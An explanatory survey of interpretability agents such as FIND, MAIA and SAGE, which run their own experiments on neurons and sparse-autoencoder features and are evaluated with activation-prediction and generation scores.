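# Interpretability agents that run their own experiments on neural networks

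## What an interpretability agent is and what it studies

An interpretability agent is a language model that runs experiments on another neural network and reports how that network, or one part of it, works. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain what goes on inside neural networks. The explanation has to come from experiments because nobody wrote the rules that such a network follows. Training adjusted millions or billions of numbers until the outputs were good enough, and left no record of what each number does. Until recently, a human researcher would look at one piece of a network, guess its job, devise a test and then usually have to guess again. An agent makes the guesses and tests them itself. The language model that does its reasoning is the agent's backbone, and the network under study is the target model.

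*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Automated Interpretability Agent. The agent received a function whose code it could not see, ran it on inputs it chose, and revised its description of the function as it saw the outputs. The functions were artificial, though many resembled parts of trained networks. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to real vision models with an agent named MAIA.

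### The loop

An agent starts with a question, forms a hypothesis, runs an experiment, and revises the hypothesis based on the result. It keeps experimenting and revising until it is ready to report. The agent interacts with the target model only indirectly, by writing a function call or a short program that ordinary software executes. The software returns the output as text, numbers or images.

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, describe a typical agent. In each round, it reviews the latest results, writes down three to five hypotheses that could explain them, and requests the next experiments with a reason for each. The run ends when the agent submits a final hypothesis without requesting more experiments. With Claude Opus 4.1 as its backbone, the agent took an average of 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls to explain one component of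 a language model. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, require their agent, HyVE, to write down before each test which result would support the hypothesis and which would refute it. If the result refutes it, HyVE starts the next attempt with the failed claim on record. *Mechanist* (2026) divides the loop among four agents under a central orchestrator, and one of the four only checks whether the conclusions trace back to experiments the system completed.

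In an invented example, an agent investigates what neuron 212 in the fifth layer of a small language model does. Here, a neuron means a unit that outputs one number for each word the model processes, and it "fires" when that number is high. The agent first searches a large collection of texts for the twenty on which the neuron fires hardest. All twenty contain the name of a weekday, so the agent hypothesizes that the neuron detects weekdays. It then writes forty sentences of its own, some with weekdays, some with other dates, and some with neither. The neuron averages 4.1 on sentences like "The shop closed on Tuesday", 3.8 on sentences like "The shop closed on 3 March", and only 0.3 on sentences like "Tuesday is my favourite day". The hypothesis is too narrow, because the neuron also fires on other dates, and too broad, because it doesn't fire on every mention of a weekday.

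The agent next hypothesizes that the neuron responds to words that date an event. It also tests whether any word after "on" has the same effect. "The shop closed on purpose" gives 0.1 and "The shop closed last Tuesday" gives 3.9, which is evidence against this alternative. These tests don't show whether the model uses the neuron, so the agent switches it off and lets the model continue "The shop closed on Tuesday". The probability that a time of day such as "morning" comes next falls from 0.20 to 0.08, while undated sentences continue much as before. The agent reports that the neuron marks words that date an event and helps the model predict a time of day after them. It includes the measurements and notes that it tried only English sentences.

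### What there is to study inside a network

Most of the agents in the recent literature study transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates the vector at every position. An activation is a value the network computes for a particular input, using weights that stay the same across inputs. A neuron's activation is a single number, but *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses "activation" for the whole vector at one layer and one position.

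The running vector at a position is called the residual stream. Every component of the model takes the stream as input and adds its output back, so the stream is a sum of many contributions. The two main kinds of component are attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention head moves information between positions, and in a language model it can draw only on the current token and earlier ones. An MLP layer works on each position separately, and its internal units are the model's neurons. *Weight Patching* (2026) gives the contribution of a single neuron as $a_j w_j$, where $a_j$ is the neuron's activation and $w_j$ is a fixed vector learned in training. Because the contributions are added together, an experimenter can remove or replace one neuron's contribution and leave the rest of that sum unchanged. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the stream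 into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores are converted into probabilities for the next token.

Neurons are convenient to study and often disappointing. Many respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition: as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) puts it, networks compress many features into overlapping directions, which makes explanations of single neurons fragile and often misleading. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo the compression. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the target model's activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few directions out of a very large set. In the notation of Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*:

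$$\hat{h} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_f z_f d_f$$

Here $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction, $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant, $d_f$ is the direction of feature $f$, and $z_f$ is the strength of that feature on the current input. Nearly all features have zero strength on any given input. The dictionary in their experiments holds 131,072 features for one layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open model from Google. Features tend to have a clearer meaning than neurons, but the method can split one concept across several features or merge several concepts into one feature.

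A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a particular task. A much-studied circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, consists of 26 attention heads that complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that occurs only once. Software can already locate the components of a circuit fairly well. People still do most of the work of explaining what each component does, but some agents try to do this too.

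### Watching and intervening

The simplest operation is to find the inputs that activate a unit most. The experimenter runs the target model over a large dataset, records the unit's activation on each input, and keeps the set $E = \{x : f(x) > \eta\}$, where $f(x)$ is the activation on input $x$ and $\eta$ is a threshold. The twenty weekday texts in the invented run came from such a search.

The logit lens is also purely observational. It applies the model's final step to an intermediate layer, as if the model had to stop there and answer:

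$$p = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{LN}(h))$$

The vector $h$ is the residual stream at the chosen layer, LN is the model's final normalisation (a rescaling of the vector), and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. In one example from Lincroft and colleagues, the state at the token "Tower" in layer 20 yields "France" as the top word and "Paris" as the third. The reading is approximate, because later layers may overwrite a word that ranks first at layer 10, and information that the model relies on may not appear as a top-ranked word.

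Other operations change something and measure the effect. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and compares the model's output before and after. The effect of setting activation $a$ to zero on input $x$ is the difference between the normal output $M(x)$ and the ablated output $M_{a \leftarrow 0}(x)$. If the model loses an ability when the component is removed, the component was necessary for that ability on the inputs tested.

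Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another input. For example, suppose a model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on the Eiffel prompt and stores one activation, runs the Colosseum prompt normally for comparison, and then runs the Colosseum prompt again with the stored value patched in. If the model now answers "Paris", replacing that one activation was enough to change the answer. If it still answers "Rome", the relevant information was somewhere else.

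Steering pushes the model in a chosen direction: $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a vector, for example the direction of a sparse-autoencoder feature, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes an Anthropic demonstration of a close variant, which fixes a feature's strength at a set value. Asked how to get to the grocery store down the street, Claude 3 Sonnet normally answered "Walk." With a feature for transit infrastructure fixed at five times its usual maximum, it answered "Walk across the bridge". When Ronge and colleagues repeated such experiments on Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, the effects depended heavily on the layer, the strength and the context. A single steering result, whether a striking success or a failure, is therefore weak evidence about what a feature means.

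All these interventions share a limit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines them as tests of whether an internal variable is necessary, sufficient or causally relevant "on a specified distribution", so a finding is established only for the kind of prompts tested.

### One-shot labelling, and why a label is only a hypothesis

Before agents, automated interpretability mostly meant one-shot labelling, in which a model is given a fixed set of results for a neuron and writes a description without running further experiments. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which does this for vision networks. MILAN represents a neuron by the 15 images that activate it most, with the active regions $E$ marked, and searches for the description $d$ that maximises $\log p(d \mid E) - \log p(d)$. The first term rewards descriptions that fit the marked regions,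 and the second penalises descriptions that would fit any neuron. The paper acknowledges that these regions do not completely characterise what the neuron does in the network.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) did the same for text on a much larger scale in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the method in *Automated Interpretability*. The target model is run on 50,000 texts, and GPT-4 then writes a label for each neuron based on the 20 texts that activate it most. A second copy of GPT-4 uses only the label to predict the neuron's activations on other text. The label's score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. OpenAI's page on the 2023 study reports labels for all 307,200 neurons of the GPT-2 model studied. More than 1,000 labels scored 0.8 or higher, but the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI acknowledged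 that even the high-scoring labels describe a correlation and might fail on unfamiliar text.

Labels with high scores can still be inaccurate. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels that scored at least 0.8 and wrote new test sentences for each. The neurons fired on 64% of the inputs that fitted their labels, and only half of the inputs on which they fired fitted the labels. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. Within this high-scoring group, labels with higher scores were not more accurate (the correlation was −0.1).

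Huang and colleagues also explain how a wrong label can earn a perfect score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its label is "year 2000 and 2001". The score is based on ten texts, the five on which the neuron fires most strongly and five chosen at random. The top five all contain "2000", so the label predicts them correctly. A random text reveals the mistake only if it contains "2001". If $n$% of texts do, the chance that at least one of the five random texts does is $1 - (1 - n/100)^5$, or roughly $5n$% for small $n$. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the wrong label still gets a perfect score about 99.5% of the time. An agent can test the label directly by writing a sentence that contains "2001" and checking whether the neuron fires.

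Their other test checked whether the labelled neurons causally affect the model's answers. For example, if a group of neurons with labels about years carries the year in the prompt "The year after 2023 is", replacing their activations with the values from a prompt about 2000 should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. Across tasks of this type, intervening on neurons picked by their GPT-4 labels changed the model's answers about as much as intervening on neurons picked at random, with a partial exception for numbers. This is partly a problem with using neurons as the unit, since Huang and colleagues found no task in which intervening on a single neuron changed the model's behaviour. But the labels were also at fault, because neurons picked by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words had far stronger effects.

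Experiments do not fix every problem with one-shot labels, because some labels are too vague to test. More than 30% of the GPT-4 labels contained the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", and no experiment can refute such a label until someone decides what counts as related. Atkinson and Feucht make the same criticism of MAIA, and also object that predicting activations is too weak a test of an explanation.

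### How much the agent decides

Automated systems differ in who chooses the experiments. Only an agent uses the result of one experiment to decide what to try next. In a fixed pipeline, people choose the experiments in advance and a program computes the answer. One example is ACDC, a 2023 method that finds circuits by using intervention tests to prune a model's connections, with no language model interpreting the results. One-shot labelling also uses fixed experiments, but a language model interprets the results. Haklay and colleagues built a one-shot system to compare with their agent. It applies every tool to ten prompts, picks the inputs for patching at random, and gives all the results to Claude Opus 4.1 at once.

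The distinction between pipelines and agents is not sharp. OpenAI raised the scores of its labels by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples and revising the labels after seeing the neuron's activations on them. This is one round of the agent loop inside a pipeline. Agents also vary widely in how much freedom they have. HyVE writes its own plans and code but must observe, hypothesise and validate in that order, whereas the agents that Tan and colleagues tested decide how many probes to send and when to stop.

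It is unclear whether letting agents run their own experiments leads to better explanations. Schwettmann and colleagues tested agents on artificial functions in 2023, and the best agents outperformed methods that could not choose their own inputs. Haklay and colleagues tested their agent on six circuit-analysis tasks from the published literature and found that it did about as well as a one-shot system using the same underlying model.

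## Experiments on single neurons in vision models

Explanations of real neurons are hard to grade because nobody has the right answer to compare them with. Schwettmann and colleagues therefore started with FIND (Function Interpretation and Description), a benchmark of more than 2,000 functions they had built themselves, each with a correct description. A year later, MAIA moved the experiments to neurons in trained vision models.

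### Functions with known answers

The agent in FIND had a single tool, a command for running the hidden function. A thousand of the functions take numbers, including straight lines, sine waves and absolute values. Some of these add random noise or return meaningless values inside an interval that the agent has to find. Another thousand rewrite strings, for example by reversing a word and then replacing a letter. Most of the rest either look up a fact, such as a country's capital, or behave like a neuron that responds to one or two concepts. A function that looks up facts may return "undefined" for a whole region, such as Asia.

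The neuron-like functions take a word and return a number between 0 and 1. Behind each of them is Vicuna-13B, an open language model, with instructions to answer 1 if the word belongs to a hidden concept and 0 if it does not. With $p_1$ and $p_0$ as the model's weights for the two answers, the output is

$$s = \frac{p_1}{p_0 + p_1}$$

Words that people had listed as related to the concept scored 0.85 on average, and words from other concepts scored 0.08. These artificial neurons are cleaner than many real ones, so they are a fairly easy test.

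In one published run, GPT-4 investigated a function whose hidden concept was road transport. It first tested six everyday words. "Car" returned 0.98, and the other five, including "dog" and "house", returned almost nothing. The next batch mixed emotions with vehicles, and "bicycle" returned 0.41 while "airplane" returned 0.001. GPT-4's guess was now transport, and it tested more vehicles. "Bus" returned 0.98, "train" 0.13 and "boat" close to zero, so it narrowed its guess to ground transportation. A last batch fitted this guess, with 0.95 for "motorcycle" and 0.001 for "helicopter", and GPT-4 reported that the function was selective for ground transportation vehicles. That answer is slightly too broad, because trains also travel on the ground. The low score for "train" suggested that the concept was roads, but GPT-4 didn't follow it up by testing a word like "tram" or "railway".

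In another run, GPT-4 collected all the data it needed but misread it. The function stays at 9.7 for low numbers, drops steeply around $x = 5.7$, and then stays at 0.7. GPT-4 found the two plateaus and then queried every whole number from −50 to 50. The outputs at 5, 6 and 7 were 8.05, 3.81 and 1.23, but the final report placed the drop between −6 and 0. GPT-4's submitted code returns 0.7 at zero, although the function had returned 9.7 there in the first batch of queries.

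FIND scores a numeric answer by running the agent's code $g$ against the true function $f$ between −128 and 128. The answer counts as a success if

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[(f(x)-g(x))^2]}{\mathbb{E}[f(x)^2]} < 0.1$$

For the misplaced drop, this error is about 0.04, because the mistake affects only a narrow part of the range. A description can therefore pass while misdescribing the one interesting thing the function does. Even with this tolerance, GPT-4 succeeded on only 33% of the numeric functions.

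To test a description in words, a separate evaluator model reads it and picks which of three examples came from the function, so a random guess is right a third of the time. By this measure, the GPT-4 agent scored 82% on string functions, 78% on factual relations and 56% on the neuron-like functions. On string functions, it scored only 23% when its code had to reproduce the outputs exactly. A vague description is often enough to pick the right example out of three. Schwettmann and colleagues concluded that their best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It tended to capture the general behaviour and miss local detail, such as a small region where the function behaves differently. They point out that in a real network such a region could come from a bias in the training data, which an auditor would want to find.

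One-shot labelling did better on the neuron-like functions than the agent that chose all its own words. GPT-4 scored 89% without running any experiments when it received a fixed list of ten words, two of them related to the concept, along with their outputs. The agent scored 56% because it had trouble finding a first word that worked. Agents tended to open with words like "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to arachnids. Experiments helped most when the agent started from the list. That agent also scored 89% on the neuron-like functions, but it reached 92% on factual relations, against 74% for the list alone.

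Results also depended heavily on the backbone model. Agents built on Llama-2, Meta's 2023 open model, often scored no better than chance and frequently made up a function's output without running it. They averaged 1.4 exchanges with the function before reporting, compared with 4.1 for GPT-4.

### How MAIA runs an experiment

MAIA has a tool for that first step. MAIA is built on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images. At the start, GPT-4V receives the documentation for a small Python library and a prompt that sets the task. It then writes its experiments as short Python programs and receives the resulting numbers and images.

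One of the library's two parts, the `System` class, lets a program call a single neuron of the target model. MAIA specifies the model, layer and neuron number, and can then pass the neuron a list of images. For each image, it gets back the neuron's highest activation and a copy of the image with everything darkened except the region that caused that activation. The class works without new training on all the vision models tested, whereas earlier labelling methods such as MILAN required a specialised model trained on human descriptions.

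The `Tools` class supplies the images and helps to interpret them:

- `dataset_exemplars` searches the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for the 15 images that activate the neuron most.
- `text2image` generates new images from written prompts with Stable Diffusion v1.5.
- `edit_images` generates an image and then changes it according to an instruction, using a model called InstructPix2Pix. It returns the original and the edited version as a pair.
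- `describe_images` and `summarize_images` pass the highlighted regions to a fresh copy of GPT-4V that hasn't seen the hypotheses.
- `log_experiment` saves results. Anything MAIA does not log is unavailable to it in later experiments.

The pairs from `edit_images` come closest to a controlled experiment. If two images differ only in one object and the activation drops when the object goes, the object mattered. The program below is invented, but it has the form of the ones MAIA writes:

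```python
def run_experiment(system, tools):
    scenes = ["a terrier wearing a red bowtie"] * 2
    changes = ["replace the bowtie with a plain collar",
               "replace the terrier with a small child"]
    pictures, titles = tools.edit_images(scenes, changes)
    scores, regions = system.neuron(pictures)
    tools.log_experiment(scores, regions, titles, "bowtie or wearer?")
```

If the neuron responds to bowties, the first change should lower the activation and the second should leave it roughly the same. If it responds to dogs, the pattern should reverse. In one run that Rott Shaham and colleagues published, MAIA uses generated images of a bowtie on a pet and a bowtie on a child to test whether the response depends on the wearer. In another, it adds antelope horns to a horse. ImageNet probably has no photograph like that, so a search for the neuron's top images would be unlikely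 to separate the effect of the horns from that of the rest of the antelope.

MAIA usually begins with the image search. Its instructions are to summarise what the images that activate the neuron most strongly have in common, write several hypotheses, some general and some specific, test them all, and revise them only when an experiment produces higher activations than before. This revision rule steers the search towards whatever activates the neuron most, but gives little weight to an image that should have activated the neuron and didn't. The run ends when MAIA submits a longer description and a short label, such as "wheels on cars". If the neuron responds to several unrelated things, MAIA lists them, joined by "OR".

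The prompt does not give MAIA the option of reporting that a neuron has no clear function. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) criticises MAIA and similar methods on this point. Some neurons may have no well-defined function, and their top-ranked images may reflect only an average level of activity. Every neuron has 15 top images, and a capable language model can usually find something they share.

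### Predicting a neuron's activations

Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on 100 neurons from each of three networks. ResNet-152 is a conventional image classifier, DINO is a vision transformer trained without labels, and the third is the image half of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. MILAN, the one-shot labeller from 2022, described the same neurons. Eight human interpretability researchers also described a quarter of the neurons, using the same library and prompt as MAIA. They typically took seven rounds of experiments per neuron, and up to 39 for the hardest.

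The test asks whether a description predicts which new images will activate the neuron. It has four steps:

1. For each description, GPT-4 writes seven prompts for images that should activate the neuron strongly and seven for unrelated, neutral images. A label like "intricate masks" might lead to "a Venetian mask" on one side and "a red bus" on the other.
2. The prompts from all three sources go into one pool, which gives 42 per neuron.
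3. A second copy of GPT-4 takes each description in turn and picks the seven prompts from the pool that fit it best and the seven that fit it least.
4. DALL-E 3, an image generator from OpenAI, draws the images, and the neuron's average activation is measured on each group.

The shared pool is meant to catch incomplete descriptions. Suppose a neuron responds to trains and dogs, but one method's description mentions only trains. If another method's description includes dogs, the pool will contain dog prompts, and GPT-4 will treat them as neutral based on the incomplete description. The neuron then fires on these "neutral" images, which lowers the description's score. If every method misses the dogs, the pool contains no dog prompts and the omission doesn't lower any score.

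The table gives the average activations for the positive images, then for the neutral images. CLIP-Dissect is another labelling method that runs no experiments of its own.

| Network | MILAN | MAIA | CLIP-Dissect | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 / 1.42 | 3.50 / 1.33 | 3.37 / 1.14 | 4.15 / 1.34 |
| DINO | 1.03 / −0.32 | 1.93 / 0.54 | 0.44 / −0.20 | 1.97 / −0.23 |
| CLIP | 2.79 / 1.74 | 3.41 / 1.75 | 3.36 / 1.55 | 3.29 / 1.89 |

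MAIA's positive images activated the neurons more than MILAN's in all three networks. Rott Shaham and colleagues describe MAIA as often on par with the human experts. That holds for CLIP, but the experts were clearly ahead on ResNet-152, and the reported tie on DINO looks doubtful. Averaging the paper's results for each DINO layer, weighted by the number of neurons, gives about 2.75 for the experts, not the published 1.97. The same calculation gives −0.22 for MAIA's neutral images, not the published 0.54, but it matches the published score for MAIA's positive images.

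CLIP-Dissect, which takes little compute and runs no experiments, did about as well as MAIA on two of the three networks. A good description should separate the positive images from the neutral ones, so the gap between their activations matters as well as the activation on the positive images. On ResNet-152 the gap is 2.23 for CLIP-Dissect and 2.17 for MAIA, and on CLIP it is 1.81 for CLIP-Dissect and 1.66 for MAIA. When Rott Shaham and colleagues rescaled each neuron's activations so that neurons with large values did not dominate, MAIA was slightly ahead on both networks. MAIA had a large advantage only on DINO.

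The averages also hide large differences between layers. MAIA's lead over MILAN on ResNet-152 comes almost entirely from the last block of layers, where its positive images scored 7.10 and MILAN's scored 5.41. In the first residual block, MAIA's positive and neutral images scored 0.78 and 0.69, and the experts' neutral images activated the neurons more than their positive ones. Neurons this early in a network tend to respond to edges, colours and simple textures, which appear in almost any picture. A test that relies on pictures of nameable things therefore probably can't distinguish good descriptions of these neurons from bad ones.

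In a separate test, crowdworkers read a description of a neuron and chose which of four sets of photographs activated it strongly, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The photographs came from ImageNet, so the test did not depend on an image generator.

| Network | MILAN | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 66% | 79% | 85% |
| CLIP | 57% | 65% | 70% |
| DINO | 48% | 67% | 81% |

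MAIA's descriptions were more useful than MILAN's for every network, and the experts' descriptions were more useful than MAIA's. The gap between the experts and MAIA is again largest on DINO, which is consistent with the layer results, since they imply a higher score for the experts there. Together, the two tests support the claim that MAIA improved on MILAN more strongly than the claim that it matched experts.

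### Neurons with a known answer

Both tests measure how useful a description is, but neither can establish that it is correct. To test correctness, Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 synthetic neurons whose correct descriptions are known, the visual counterpart of the functions in FIND. Each combines two existing models. Grounded DINO finds objects that match a text description, and SAM traces their outlines. If the hidden description is "stripes", the synthetic neuron returns an image with the stripes highlighted and an activation equal to Grounded DINO's confidence. To MAIA, it looks like any other neuron and works with the same commands.

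Some of these neurons respond to a single concept, such as a tail or a pizza. Others respond to either of two, such as a truck or a train. A third kind responds to one concept only when another is present. For example, a neuron for dogs on leashes doesn't respond to a dog without a leash. Experiments are useful for these conditional neurons because the images that activate this one most would all show a dog and a leash together, and a description based on those images alone could easily attribute the response to the wrong object or leave out the condition.

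Human judges saw the true label next to two descriptions from different sources and chose the one that matched better. For a neuron that detects tails, the choice might be between "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals". Judges preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's in 73% of trials and the human experts' to MILAN's in 83%. MAIA and the experts were nearly even, with judges preferring MAIA's description in 53% of trials. The experts had again described only a quarter of the neurons.

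This forced choice shows which description is better, but one description wins even if both miss the leash. The synthetic neurons also cover only concepts that the detector can find, which excludes neurons that detect edges or abstract shapes, such as the wheel-and-spoke pattern shared by flowers and bicycle tyres. MAIA described neurons that respond to plain, nameable things about as well as a person with the same tools. The real networks contain many other kinds of neurons, and the experts still did better on those.

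### When the tools fail

MAIA's experiments are limited by what its image tools can produce. Stable Diffusion v1.5 often failed to follow instructions to leave something out, so a prompt for a flagpole without a flag might produce a flagpole with one. It also attached properties to the wrong object, or added and dropped things at random. InstructPix2Pix sometimes failed to remove an object, removed a different one, or changed far too much of the picture. Unusual edits, such as replacing a person with a vase, were especially unreliable.

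A failed edit can mislead the agent more than no edit. If MAIA tries to remove the bowtie from an image but the bowtie stays, the neuron keeps firing, and MAIA may wrongly conclude that the bowtie is irrelevant. Rott Shaham and colleagues report that errors like this sometimes led MAIA to a wrong answer. MAIA's prompt tells it to write "replace" instead of "remove", which reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. Agents that work on text avoid most of this problem because they can change a word in a sentence exactly as intended.

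Rott Shaham and colleagues repeated the predictive test with parts of the library missing to find out how much each tool contributed. MAIA did worse when it could only search for real images or only generate images than when it could do both. This matches FIND, where the best results came from starting with good examples and experimenting from there. When DALL-E 3 replaced Stable Diffusion, the score for positive images rose from 3.56 to 4.64 on ResNet-152 and from 3.62 to 4.34 on CLIP, but fell slightly on DINO, from 1.98 to 1.88.

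The paper concludes that MAIA is limited by its tools, not by its ability to use them. The results on two of the networks fit that conclusion, but part of the gain may have another explanation. DALL-E 3 also generated the test images, so an agent that experiments with DALL-E 3 learns how the neuron reacts to images in the same style as those in the test.

MAIA sometimes settled on a description after seeing a single striking image, so people had to watch for this. Other models of the time failed in more basic ways when used as its backbone. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro reported an activation of 14.21 for a cat picture it had never generated. The open model LLaVA-Next often wrote code that would not run. Both models copied the examples in the documentation instead of designing experiments.

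*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) later re-ran MAIA with GPT-4o, a cheaper and stronger model than GPT-4V, on neurons from two other vision networks. The first attempt produced no description for about 10 neurons in one network and 20 in the other, so the experiment had to be repeated for them. Three open vision-language models could not serve as MAIA's backbone because they failed to write working code or lost track of the images in a long prompt. All of these models are now old, so their failures are weak evidence of how a current model would perform with the same library. A 2025 workshop paper, *OpenMAIA*, which *LINE* (2026) cites, already presents a version of the agent built on open models.

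### Removing spurious features and finding biases

A description of a neuron is more convincing if someone can use it to fix a problem in the network. Rott Shaham and colleagues tried this on Spawrious, a set of computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds. In the training pictures, each breed tends to appear against a particular background, so a network can classify them accurately by recognising the jungle or the snow and ignoring the dog. The pairings are different in the test pictures. A ResNet-18 trained on this data, with 512 units in its final layer, classified 73.1% of the test pictures correctly.

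The aim was to keep only the units that respond to a breed wherever it appears. Logistic regression with an $\ell_1$ penalty, which pushes most of the weights to zero, first selected the 50 most informative units. MAIA then experimented on each unit and classified it as selective for one breed or as spurious. It often generated images of all four breeds in different settings, and if a unit's top images shared a background, it tested the background separately. The prompt listed the breeds and the possible backgrounds but not which went together, and it included an instruction to answer "spurious" when in doubt. MAIA kept 22 units, and a new classifier trained on only those units reached 83.7%.

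| Units kept | Number | Chosen with balanced data | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All units, original model | 512 | no | 0.731 |
| Top units by $\ell_1$ | 50 | no | 0.779 |
| Top units by $\ell_1$ | 22 | no | 0.757 |
| Random units | 22 | no | 0.705 |
| Units with dog captions from MILAN | 23 | no | 0.786 |
| Units with dog captions from GPT-4V | 23 | no | 0.690 |
| MAIA's choice | 22 | no | 0.837 |
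| Tuned $\ell_1$ | 147 | yes | 0.830 |
| Top units by $\ell_1$ | 22 | yes | 0.865 |

The row for GPT-4V captions gives the paper's best evidence that the experiments themselves made a difference. The captions came from the same model that MAIA uses, but here it only looked at the images that activated each unit most and ran no experiments. Selecting units from these captions worked no better than selecting them at random. The reason is that if a unit's top images all show a corgi on a beach, a caption will mention the dog whether the unit responds to the corgi or to the sand. Telling the two apart requires testing images of a corgi somewhere else or another breed on the beach. The comparison is imperfect, because people turned the captions into a selection by keeping every unit whose caption mentioned dogs, whereas MAIA was asked directly whether each unit was spurious.

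The last two rows show results with a small balanced dataset, in which every breed appears equally with every background. With 320 such pictures, the ordinary statistical method picked 22 units that reached 86.5%, slightly better than MAIA's 83.7%. The agent is therefore most useful when balanced data is not available. The task may also have been easier for MAIA than it would be with photographs. Stable Diffusion v1.4 made the Spawrious pictures and MAIA generated its test images with v1.5, so those images probably looked much like the ones the network had been trained on. MAIA's result also comes from a single selection of units on a single dataset.

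In the other application, MAIA looked for biases in a whole classifier. Rott Shaham and colleagues connected it to the score that ResNet-152 gives to one ImageNet class, instead of to a neuron. They asked it to find situations in which the object is present but the score is low, or in which the classifier favours one variety of the object over others. This took little more than a new prompt, since a class score, like a neuron's activation, is a number that depends on an image. MAIA generated pictures of each class in different settings and reported which pictures scored poorly. For some classes, such as flagpoles, it found no bias.

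Rott Shaham and colleagues present this as an exploratory experiment that reveals only broad kinds of failure. They did not measure how many of the reported biases were real or how many MAIA missed, and they warn that MAIA's failure to find a problem is not evidence that none exists. The flagpole result covers only the pictures MAIA tried, which the classifier scored similarly, and it depends on Stable Diffusion having drawn them correctly.

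## Experiments on features and neurons in language models

An agent that studies a language model writes its own test sentences, so it does not need image tools, which were the weakest part of MAIA's experiments. It also gets more detailed measurements, because the target model returns an activation for every token instead of one for the whole input. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a feature that activates on "can't" in "The man can't swim" is responding only to "The man can't". The agent can also steer the model with the feature and read the effect in the text the model then writes.

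### Testing a label with new sentences

Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, built an agent of this kind for sparse-autoencoder features. It starts from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores the most strongly activating texts for the features of many open models, usually with a one-shot label. GPT-5 reads the top ten texts for a feature and writes four hypotheses, including at least one about what should not activate it. For each hypothesis, it writes a test sentence, runs it through the target model and reads the activations. It then accepts the hypothesis, rejects it, narrows it, or keeps it and tries a different sentence. Separate prompts give GPT-5 the roles of explainer, designer, analyser and reviewer. The reviewer can ask for more tests up to three times before the system writes its final explanation. If several unrelated hypotheses survive, the explanation lists them all.

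One of the features comes from layer 23 of Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba. According to its one-shot label, it detects English negative contractions ending in "n't". But when SAGE wrote sentences with "won't" and "don't", the feature's activation stayed at zero. In the final explanation, the feature detects only the ending of "can't".

### Predicting activations and generating text

Researchers score explanations like these in two main ways. One is the activation-prediction score already used for one-shot neuron labels. A language model called the simulator reads the explanation and predicts an activation $\hat{a}_i$ for each token $i$ of an unseen text. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions and the real activations $a_i$:

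$$r = \frac{\sum_i (\hat{a}_i - \bar{\hat{a}})(a_i - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat{a}_i - \bar{\hat{a}})^2 \, \sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}}$$

The bars mark averages over all tokens. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a prediction unrelated to the real activations scores about 0. In SAGE's version, the simulator gives a probability to each activation level from 0 to 10, and the prediction is the probability-weighted average of the levels.

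A text-generation score works in the opposite direction. A language model that sees only the explanation writes $N$ new sentences, and the score is the share of them that activate the feature:

$$G = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\max_t f(x_i, t) > \tfrac{1}{2} f_{\max}\right]$$

Here $f(x_i, t)$ is the feature's activation at token $t$ of sentence $x_i$, and $f_{\max}$ is the highest activation in the agent's ten starting texts. Atkinson and Feucht describe an older method, SASC, which measures how many standard deviations the average activation rises on the generated text.

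The "n't" label can pass the prediction test and fail the generation test. In an invented example, the unseen text has 30 tokens. The feature's activation is 10 on the ending of "can't", which occurs three times, and 0 everywhere else, including on the ending of a single "don't". A simulator using the label predicts 10 for all four contractions and 0 for the other 26 tokens. It is wrong about only one token, so the correlation between predicted and actual activations is 0.85. A language model then uses the same label to write ten sentences with contractions such as "don't", "won't" and "isn't". Only two contain "can't", so the generation score is 0.2.

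The prediction test was lenient because, as with the "year 2000 and 2001" label, the text contained few near misses, whereas sentences written from an overly broad label contain many. The real scores follow the same pattern, with the one-shot labels in this feature's layer averaging 0.65 for prediction and 0.09 for generation.

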